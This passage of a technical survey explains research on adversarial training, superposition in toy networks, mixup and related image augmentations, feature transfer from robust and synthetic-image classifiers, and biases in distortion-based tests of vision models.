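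Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks. Their evidence also depends on an autoencoder's estimate of the manifold and on a diffusion model used as a proxy for the ideal classifier.

These proofs apply least to language models. None covers transformers, the architecture behind current language models, or training to predict the next token. The gradient theorem also requires a smooth surface with well-defined directions along and across it, and the token embeddings that Robinson and colleagues tested did not form one.

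## Small networks whose true features are known

The proofs about mixup don't cover superposition, which researchers study in *toy models*, tiny networks trained on artificial data. The experimenter chooses the features and can see directly in the weights how the network stores each one. In a real image classifier, the true features are unknown, so if an SAE finds fewer features after adversarial training, the network may have lost some, or the SAE may have missed them.

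### The standard set-up

Most of this work builds on a model from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is absent (0) with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then tries to rebuild it:

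$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature $i$ has its own column $W_i$ of $W$, which is a vector in the compressed space. The biases $b$ shift each output before the ReLU. Training lowers the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

An arrow's length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of stored features, and dividing it by $m$ gives the *features per dimension*, $\|W\|_F^2/m$. A value above 1 means the network is using superposition. The interference between two features is the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$. For arrows of length 1, it is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

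When every feature is always present, the network stores only the $m$ most important ones. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in tighter arrangements, such as five vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features, one hidden dimension, $W = [1, -1]$ and no biases. The network stores a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and rebuilds the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

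| Input | Stored number | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network reconstructs either feature perfectly when it appears alone, because ReLU sets the other feature's negative value to zero. The network fails only when both are present.

Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. Opposite storage then has an average squared error of $p^2/3$. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average value of the second has an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 0.1$, the errors are about 0.003 for opposite storage and 0.031 for storing one feature. Opposite storage has the lower error until $p$ reaches 4/7, or about 57%.

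The same arithmetic applies to mixup. A blend contains a feature if either of its two inputs did, so a feature present in 10% of inputs is present in 19% of blends. Two such features appear together in 3.6% of blends, compared with 1% of ordinary inputs. Superposition should therefore raise the loss more under mixup, and the network might represent fewer features as a result. This is only a prediction, because the main toy-model experiments on artificial inputs used adversarial training instead.

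### How overlap helps an attacker

If a network represents 100 features as unit vectors spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the dot product of any two is typically about plus or minus 0.2. Before the bias and ReLU, the network's reading of one feature is that feature's own value plus or minus about 0.2 times each of the other 99. On ordinary inputs few of the 99 are present, and the bias and ReLU can remove most of the interference. But an attacker can change all 99 slightly at once, each in the direction that adds to the error. A perturbation of a given total size can then move the reading $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as far as it could without superposition.

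Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations 80% as large as the input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested both directions of cause and effect more thoroughly. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were present from always to 10% of the time. They attacked each network with perturbations 10% as large as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave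 fewer outputs for an attacker to disturb.

They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the adversarially trained network had about half as much interference between features on average.

The amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability in two cases. As features became sparser, networks went through a range where they stored features in opposite pairs, and vulnerability fell in that range even though superposition had increased. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

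The two-feature example suggests one possible reason. When the first feature is present at 0.8, the reading for its partner is −0.8, so a small perturbation can't push that reading above zero and make the partner appear. Many pairs in a crowded arrangement overlap only slightly, which gives less protection. The features-per-dimension measure doesn't distinguish between these arrangements, and it leaves out the biases, which affect how much interference reaches the output.

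### Which features adversarial training removes

Features per dimension can fall because some features disappear or because all the features' arrows get a little shorter. Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) used the same set-up to find out which happens, counting a feature as dropped if its arrow was shorter than 0.01. The network dropped more features under adversarial training than under ordinary training at all four sparsity levels tested, which were between 0.78 and 0.90.

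Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. At a sparsity of 0.7 or below, both kinds of network drop most features, and at 0.98 or above both keep them all. Networks also normally drop features when they are short of space. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes ordinary toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions but still drop some, even though all the features are equally important.

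To see how the features were arranged, Elimadi rescaled every arrow to the same length and added up each feature's interference with all the others. For the features that the adversarially trained network kept, the total was close to −1. A feature has this total if one other feature points in the opposite direction and all the rest are at right angles to it. The dropped features had higher totals, some of them positive. Elimadi concludes that the network drops features whose interference is harmful. But a dropped feature has an arrow of almost no length, so it causes almost no interference at the end of training. Rescaling magnifies this tiny arrow, and its direction may be weak evidence of why the network dropped the feature. Tracking the arrows during training would be a better test.

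In a further experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features stood for "non-robust" features, patterns that help on clean data but that a small perturbation can erase. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The size of the attack helps explain the exact match. The attack scales with the whole input, which the strong features dominate. With these settings, it is roughly five to seven times as large as the highest value a weak feature can take, so it can completely swamp any weak feature, and storing one is of little use to the network. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features far smaller than the attack, but not where the cutoff lies for features of intermediate strength.

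### Attacks that follow the interference pattern

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then gives each class a score. Recomputing the sums after an attack shows whether the correct class has changed, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

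They proved which small perturbation $\delta$ does most to raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Here $W_e$ holds the arrows for the inputs, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions the network uses to compute the two class scores. The attack changes each input number according to how well its arrow lines up with the difference between those directions. With superposition, the arrows of unrelated classes also line up with this difference, so the attack changes their inputs too. The perturbation therefore looks arbitrary, even though the geometry of the arrows and directions determines it.

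Projected gradient descent, the search algorithm used in adversarial training, found nearly the same perturbations as predicted, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions score about 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

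Inside the network, these attacks slightly activate many unrelated features in a particular combination. Natural inputs rarely produce such combinations, so ordinary training does little to make the network robust to them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expect perturbations that exploit superposition to be off-manifold in general.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, interference between class directions predicted how attacks affected the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, enough for each class to have its own direction. But the wider layer barely reduced the vulnerability, as accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network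 vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

Interference earlier in the network could still contribute. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this experiment measures only interference between the class directions at the end, not between features in the middle layers. Stevinson and colleagues also trained these classifiers with mixup and CutMix but didn't report a control without these methods, so it is unclear whether blended images affected the geometry.

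### Counting features in larger networks

The true features of larger networks are unknown, so researchers use indirect measures. Gorton and Lewis fitted SAEs to ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. With the same number of active units, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

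Adversarial images also activated more SAE units than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active units rose from 126 to 351 under the stronger of two attacks. Interference would have this effect, but an SAE might also turn on many units for any unfamiliar activations. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate these explanations.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a different answer. They fit an SAE to a layer and calculate each unit's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The number of *effective features* is

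$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons in the layer. If four units have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one unit has 70% of the activation and three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the rarely used units count for less. Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy models, where its correlation with the known amount of superposition was 0.94.

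They then applied adversarial training to networks of various sizes on image tasks with two to ten classes. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the number of effective features should have fallen every time. Instead, the result depended on how hard the task was relative to the network's capacity:

- **Easy tasks.** With two classes, adversarial training raised the count, in some cases to double.
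- **Harder tasks.** With ten classes, the count fell by as much as 60%. It also fell more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, than on handwritten digits.
- **Network width.** Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.
- **Depth.** In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and late layers gained up to four times as many. When the network was a quarter as wide, the late gain disappeared.

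Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to prune features. This may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition in a ResNet-18. Their network had to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it had much less spare capacity than one trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose, though, because the two papers used different measures.

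The pattern has exceptions. In some networks, mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it, and some two-class networks ended up with fewer features than three-class ones. The measure can also rise without any new features. In the four-unit example, $F$ rises from 2.6 to 4 if the network uses the same four features more evenly, so some of the apparent gains might come from more even use. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks, and acknowledge that it depends on the quality of the SAE.

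### Does having fewer features make a model easier to interpret?

People often find adversarially trained image models easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this is because a network has to lose superposition to become robust. It would then represent fewer features, which would make it easier to interpret but less capable.

The toy experiments of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi support part of this, since adversarial training reduced the number of stored features. But a network that has to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions is short of space by design. The results of Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with more room can become robust while gaining features. Stevinson and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, but their wider classifiers remained vulnerable even when the class directions interfered little with each other. Some of the vulnerability that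 adversarial training has to fix may therefore be unrelated to the number of features a network stores.

None of the four studies measured whether people or tools could interpret the robust networks more easily. The features that remained in Elimadi's networks were still in superposition, with two features sharing a direction and distinguished only by sign. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a controlled test using adversarial training, found that simpler representations don't guarantee smaller circuits.

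If large robust networks are easier to interpret even when they have more features, the reason must be which features they have or how they use them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may replace obscure shortcuts with features closer to the ones people use. Srinivas and colleagues' theory of why robust networks have clearer gradient pictures also doesn't involve the number of features.

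In Elimadi's experiment with weak and strong features, the 70 dropped features made up less than 0.3% of the total squared signal, so the network could lose 70% of its features with hardly any increase in average reconstruction error on clean inputs. Once a feature's arrow has shrunk to nothing, no probe or SAE can recover the feature from the compressed activations. This loss would matter if a later task depended on a faint feature, such as a slight difference in texture between two similar species, although adversarially trained image models can still transfer well to new tasks. It also limits the use of a robust model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one, because adversarial training may have removed the faint features that the ordinary model relies on.

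## Image classifiers trained on natural, mixed, adversarial and generated images

Researchers can see which features adversarial training removes from a toy network, but in an image classifier they have to infer this by comparing networks. They train the same architecture on different sets of images, then examine each network's activations and reuse it on new tasks. Most of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and later work has revised some of their conclusions.

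### How much of an image survives blending

The autoencoders that Harris and colleagues used to compare mixup with CutMix were *variational autoencoders* (VAEs). Instead of a single code for each image, a VAE produces a range of likely codes, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each number in the code. Training pulls every range towards a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For one number in the code, the divergence from that distribution is

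$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

If the encoder ignores the image, $\mu$ is 0, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the image narrows the number down to about 1, with a variance of 0.1, the divergence is about 1.2. The total over the whole code therefore indicates how much the code depends on the image. The measurement had three steps:

1. Train one VAE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on mixed images.
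2. Give ordinary test images to the encoder trained on mixed images, and average the total divergence. This gives an upper limit on the information that the two VAEs' codes share.
3. Pass the test images through the ordinary VAE, give its reconstructions to the other encoder, and average again. The reconstructions contain only what the ordinary VAE kept, so this gives a lower limit.

| Training images | Upper limit | Lower limit | Reconstruction error |
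|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.05 | 74.40 | 0.256 |
| Mixup | 70.38 | 68.58 | 0.288 |
| CutMix | 83.17 | 79.46 | 0.254 |

The differences are several times larger than the variation across five repeats. But the calculation assumes that the codes for ordinary images, taken together, follow a standard normal distribution. Training encourages this only for the images a VAE trains on, and in two of the three rows those images are mixed. This mismatch may account for part of the differences. The higher reconstruction error after mixup is separate evidence that detail was lost.

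These figures describe autoencoders, so Harris and colleagues checked classifiers using Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. The values in each heat map summed to 146 on average after ordinary training, 162 after mixup and 131 after CutMix. Mixup and CutMix again had opposite effects, but a higher sum doesn't show that a network retains less information.

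### Neural collapse and the last layer

Late in ordinary training, the last layer of a classifier settles into a simple pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and called *neural collapse*. The activations for all training images of a class converge towards one point. The points for different classes are equally far from the centre and from each other. With $C$ classes, the angle between any two points, measured from the centre, has cosine $-1/(C-1)$, so it is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The weights that compute each class's score point in the same direction as that class's activations.

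In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined how mixup affects this pattern. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on three image datasets, picked three classes at random from each, and projected the last-layer activations of blended training images onto a plane. Blends of two images from the same class landed at that class's usual point, whatever the mixing weight. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the boundary between the classes, with even blends near the middle. In a network trained without mixup, the activations for blends scattered between the class points.

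The channels depend on the loss function. With squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, the blends lay on straight lines between the class points. Fisher and colleagues also calculated the best arrangement by letting the activations take any value and assuming that the class weights have the collapsed pattern. This arrangement correctly puts same-class blends at the class points, but the predicted channels are shorter than those they saw on two of the datasets.

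They use this geometry to explain why mixup improves *calibration*, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Near the middle of a channel, the network's confidence is low and a small disturbance can push the activations across the boundary, so confidence and accuracy fall together. The explanation assumes that difficult test images behave like slightly disturbed blends.

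On CIFAR-100, mixup raised test accuracy from 80.0% to 81.4% for the convolutional network and from 60.0% to 69.8% for the transformer. Fisher and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy with mixup and reused them for the networks trained without it, so those settings may not have been the best for the networks without mixup.

With or without mixup, a fully collapsed last layer retains little information about differences within a class, such as a dog's breed, so neural collapse alone can't explain why Yun and colleagues' mixup network did worse than their ordinary one at object detection. The explanation may lie in earlier layers.

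### Mixing pixels and mixing hidden states

Mixup trains the output to change linearly as one image turns into another. It might do this by making every layer more linear, but Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022) found otherwise in *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?* They measured a layer's non-linearity as

$$\left\| \hat{f}(\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2) - \big(\lambda \hat{f}(x_1)+(1-\lambda)\hat{f}(x_2)\big) \right\| ,$$

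where $\hat f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, rescaled to length 1. In words, this is the distance between the activations for a blend and the blend of the two images' activations. In a network trained on 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, mixup made the first and last layers more linear and several middle layers less linear.

The rescaling makes the middle layers' scores hard to interpret. Suppose a layer is perfectly linear, and two images produce activations of equal length at right angles to each other. An even blend then scores 0.29 instead of 0, because the rescaling stretches the blend's activations to length 1, while the average of the two images' activations has length 0.71. A layer that separates images better can therefore score as less linear, and some of the rise after mixup could reflect better separation.

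Chaudhry and colleagues applied mixup to unlabelled images instead, training the network so that its output for a blend of images matched the blend of its outputs for the separate images. Nearly all layers became more linear, and mixing four images at a time strengthened the effect. This version needed about 500 labels to reach 70% accuracy, compared with about 1,800 for ordinary mixup, but it also learned from a large set of unlabelled images.

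Manifold mixup (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) trains the middle layers directly on blends. At each training step, the method picks a layer at random and runs two batches of images up to that layer. It blends their activations and labels, then runs the blended activations through the remaining layers. If the chosen layer is always the input, this is ordinary mixup.

Manifold intrusion in pixel space creates a conflict between labels that lasts throughout training, because the images are fixed. In a hidden layer, training can rearrange the activations until the conflict disappears. Verma and colleagues argue that this rearrangement flattens each class, so that its activations vary in fewer directions.

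They tested this on networks trained on handwritten digits by calculating the singular values of each class's activations, which measure how far the activations spread in each direction.

| Training | Largest value | Sum of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.5 |
| Mixup on pixels | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.0 |
| Manifold mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.3 |

Compared with ordinary training, mixup on pixels reduced the spread of the features more in the main direction than in the others, so the remaining spread was less concentrated in that direction. Manifold mixup reduced the spread in every direction and made it more concentrated in the main one.

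Verma and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, manifold mixup can reach zero loss while each class varies in only $D-C+1$ of a layer's $D$ dimensions, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and a 512-unit layer, each class can still vary in 503 dimensions. The theorem therefore predicts strong flattening only when a layer has about as many dimensions as there are classes, so something else must contribute to the flattening in wider layers.

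Manifold mixup also improved accuracy. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an error of 4.83% after ordinary training, 3.82% after mixup on pixels and 2.95% after manifold mixup. Flattening may still reduce accuracy on later tasks that depend on differences within the original classes.

### Patterns that people can't see

Unlike mixed images, adversarial images look almost the same as the originals. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbations change patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class. Many researchers at the time instead regarded a network's errors on such images as flukes of high-dimensional geometry or limited data.

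They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

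A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training does not penalize such features, since they lower the loss as well as any others.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone by building training sets that look entirely mislabelled. For example, they made small changes to a photograph of a cat until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then labelled it "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

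| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will call every real cat a dog and misclassify every other class in the same way. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also worked on natural photographs.

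In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features. They adjusted a randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations matched those for a target image, then gave the adjusted image the target's label. A network trained normally on these "robustified" images had some resistance to attack. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the resistance almost disappeared.

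Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated these experiments on CIFAR-10 and confirmed the main results, but found that training on robustified images protects a network much less than adversarial training does. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while one trained normally on robustified images kept 2.0%. Crawford and colleagues found that robustified images still contain non-robust features, which a network can learn through ordinary training.

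They also found that some attacks don't use predictive features. To identify these "adversarial bugs", they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. A perturbation that also changes the copies' predictions probably alters a pattern that all the networks learned from the data, while one that has little effect on the copies probably exploits a quirk of one set of weights. Many weak attacks were adversarial bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed non-robust features.

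A further test used perturbations that fooled one network but not its copies. Applying the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training restored the correct label for about 86% of these images. With standard attacks, about 95% of images kept the wrong label after the same changes. Interference between features in superposition might cause some of these bugs, if different copies arrange their features differently.

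The original explanation therefore holds for many adversarial images but not all, and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes. They also point out that if a network relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation of its behaviour that shows only recognisable objects leaves out part of what the network uses.

### Turning activations back into pictures

If adversarial training discourages a network from using imperceptible patterns, its activations should correspond more closely to what people see. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) with pairs of ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. They took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until it produced the same activations as the other in the layer before the class scores.

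For the ordinary network, the adjusted photograph usually looked much the same, although its activations nearly matched those of the target, a completely different picture. For the robust network, the photograph came to resemble the target. This was also true when the target was an object from a class outside the training data or a structured random pattern, so the robust network's features weren't limited to the classes it was trained on.

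Engstrom and colleagues also used the robust network to blend photographs. They averaged its activations for two photographs and then searched for an image that would produce the average. The results changed plausibly from one picture to the other, without the half-transparent shapes that averaging pixels produces. When they adjusted an image to activate a single unit of the robust network as strongly as possible, recognisable objects or parts appeared, whereas the ordinary network produced mostly meaningless patterns.

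All of these pictures are made by following gradients, and robust networks have clearer gradients, as Srinivas and colleagues later explained. A search might therefore find a recognisable picture first even if meaningless pictures would match the activations equally well. Engstrom and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting how far the search could move from the starting photograph. In the robust network, the search couldn't get close to the target's activations until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. This is good evidence that close matches are harder to find, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

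### Lower accuracy but better transfer

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on its original task, but in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that this loss often doesn't carry over to new tasks. The result was unexpected because more accurate ImageNet networks generally transfer better.

They trained four network architectures on ImageNet, normally and at several adversarial strengths, and reused them on 12 other image datasets. In *fixed-feature transfer*, they froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on top. In *full-network transfer*, they continued training all the weights. They chose the best settings with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with others. The results for six of the datasets, in percent, were:

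| Dataset | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, robust | Full, ordinary | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Textures | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

Across all 12 datasets, the robust networks' average advantage was about 5 points with fixed features and less than 1 point with full retraining. More than half of the fixed-feature advantage came from the two CIFAR datasets, and without them it averaged about 2.7 points.

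In one architecture, strong adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after further training on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks with equally strong adversarial training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, although increasing one usually reduces the other.

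The best perturbation size for adversarial training was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image detail was the reason. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels on a side, so they lack fine detail even when enlarged for an ImageNet network. When the team shrank the other datasets' images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best perturbation sizes became similar to those for CIFAR. This result supports the concern from toy models that adversarial training removes faint features, and suggests that the loss matters only when a new task needs those features.

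As width increased, transfer performance kept improving for robust networks but levelled off or fell for ordinary ones. The extra effective features that Bereska and colleagues found in wider robust networks may be one reason, though they didn't test transfer.

Salman and colleagues found that robust networks also did better than ordinary ones when reused for object detection, whereas Yun and colleagues had found that networks trained with mixup did worse. The robust networks transferred better than networks trained on stylised images, in which an algorithm replaces an object's natural texture with that of a painting.

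*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial pretraining can lower a simplified transformer's accuracy on clean inputs even with unlimited data. The transformer's inputs are points drawn from bell-shaped clusters, so the proof doesn't cover image classifiers directly.

### Replacing photographs with generated images

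In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on generated images alone. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make synthetic copies of ImageNet from little more than the class names. Some of the images were clearly wrong. The prompt "papillon" produced butterflies instead of the dog breed, and some images with unusual backgrounds left out the object.

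On real ImageNet photographs, the best network trained on the full synthetic set scored 42.9%, while two networks trained on real photographs scored 76.1% and 80.1%. But when Sariyildiz and colleagues froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers for ten other datasets, the synthetic network averaged 68.4% and the other two averaged 65.7% and 66.5%. A network with random weights averaged 16.6%, so most of the synthetic network's score came from its learned features.

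Sariyildiz and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet itself, which helps explain the difference. They kept the features of the network trained on synthetic images but trained a new linear classifier on real ImageNet photographs, and accuracy rose from 42.9% to 70.4%. The network had therefore already learned most of the features needed to recognise real objects. Much of the original failure came from its original classifier, which had learned to match features to classes using generated images.

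However, the transfer comparison isn't fully matched. The synthetic network trained on many different crops of each image, while the two real-image networks used other training recipes. In a smaller, 100-class version, this cropping raised accuracy by 14.6 points for synthetic images but only 0.8 for real ones. That version is a fairer comparison because the real-image network used the same cropping. In it, the synthetic network transferred better only with more data, averaging 63.2% with 50 times as many images, against 58.4% for the real-image network. The generator had also learned from a vast collection of real images, so the synthetic training set indirectly drew on far more photographs than ImageNet contains.

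Sariyildiz and colleagues then compared the features of the 100-class networks on real images, using four measures:

- **Sparsity**, the share of feature values close to zero. The network trained on photographs had the sparsest features. Among the synthetic networks, sparsity rose with the variety of the training images.
- **Distance within classes**, the average distance between the features of two images from the same class. More varied synthetic images produced larger distances.
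- **Redundancy**, the average strength of correlation between pairs of features. It rose faster for the network trained on photographs as the test images became less like ImageNet.
- **Coding length**, an estimate of how much space is needed to describe the features. It was about the same for photographs and for ten times as many synthetic images.

Redundancy may explain why the networks trained on synthetic images transferred well. On unfamiliar images, the features of the network trained on photographs increasingly repeated one another, which gave a new linear classifier less distinct information. But photographs also produced the sparsest features, and sparser features went with better performance among the synthetic networks, which suggests a different conclusion. Neither measure predicts transfer by itself. Sariyildiz and colleagues made this comparison using the generator's default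 settings, which did not produce the best transfer.

### Distance from the manifold

Features can transfer better even when some training images are less natural, which suggests that distance from the manifold does not by itself determine transfer. Sariyildiz and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, using images from Stable Diffusion, which normally removes noise over 50 steps. Images made in only 5 steps were still visibly noisy, but networks trained on them transferred surprisingly well. Making the generator follow the prompt less closely also made some images less realistic, but it raised average transfer from 63.0% to 68.4%, probably because the images became more varied.

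The new task matters too. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the same adversarial perturbations, and so the same distance from the original photographs, were close to ideal for one dataset and too strong for another. None of the experiments in this section measured distance from the manifold, and comparing blends, perturbations and generated images would require a common scale. Distance probably matters at the extreme, since pure noise has no objects to learn from.

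The mislabelled training sets offer a more controlled comparison because both contained slightly altered photographs that looked normal but had the wrong labels. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial images learned something that helped them classify natural photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations designed to fool one network but not its copies, and training on these images did not have this effect. Only the ordinary adversarial perturbations contained patterns that also occur in natural images.

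## Image tests whose scores depend on the training distortion

Researchers often test what a vision model relies on by distorting its test images. They cut a photograph into tiles and shuffle them, or cover part of it with a black rectangle, and use the fall in accuracy to measure how much the model relied on what they removed. But the distortion also adds features, such as the straight edges of the tiles or the rectangle. A network trained with CutMix was trained on images with pasted rectangles, while an ordinary network was not. The two can therefore get different scores even if they rely equally on the property the distortion removes. Unlike evaluation awareness in language models, this effect doesn't require the network to detect that it is being tested.

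### Shuffled patches that look like trucks

Shuffling the tiles of a photograph preserves the texture inside each tile but breaks up the overall shape. Researchers have usually interpreted a large drop in accuracy on shuffled images as a sign that the network relies on shape. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) looked at which wrong answers networks gave. They trained five ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, cut the test images into 4×4 grids and shuffled the tiles. The networks consistently mistook the shuffled images for trucks. Strong horizontal and vertical edges are typical of trucks, and shuffling had added such edges to every image. An ordinary ImageNet network tended to classify shuffled images as envelopes.

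Their *data interference index* measures this effect. For each class, they count how many more images a network wrongly assigns to it after the distortion than before, ignoring classes where the number falls. They average these increases over five networks trained from different random seeds and find the class with the largest average. The index is that class's average share of the total increase, multiplied by its average increase (scaled for the number of classes). It is high when a distortion causes many new errors and most of them go to the same class in every network.

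For shuffled CIFAR-10 images, the index was 2.82 after ordinary training, 2.40 after mixup, 0.59 after FMix and 0.31 after CutMix. For random noise, it was 0.09 after ordinary training. No set value of the index marks a test as biased, so it is useful mainly for comparing models. But the index also doubles when a network makes twice as many new errors with the same distribution over the classes. Some of the difference between ordinary training and CutMix may therefore reflect the number of errors rather than their cause.

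### Two tests of shape bias that disagree

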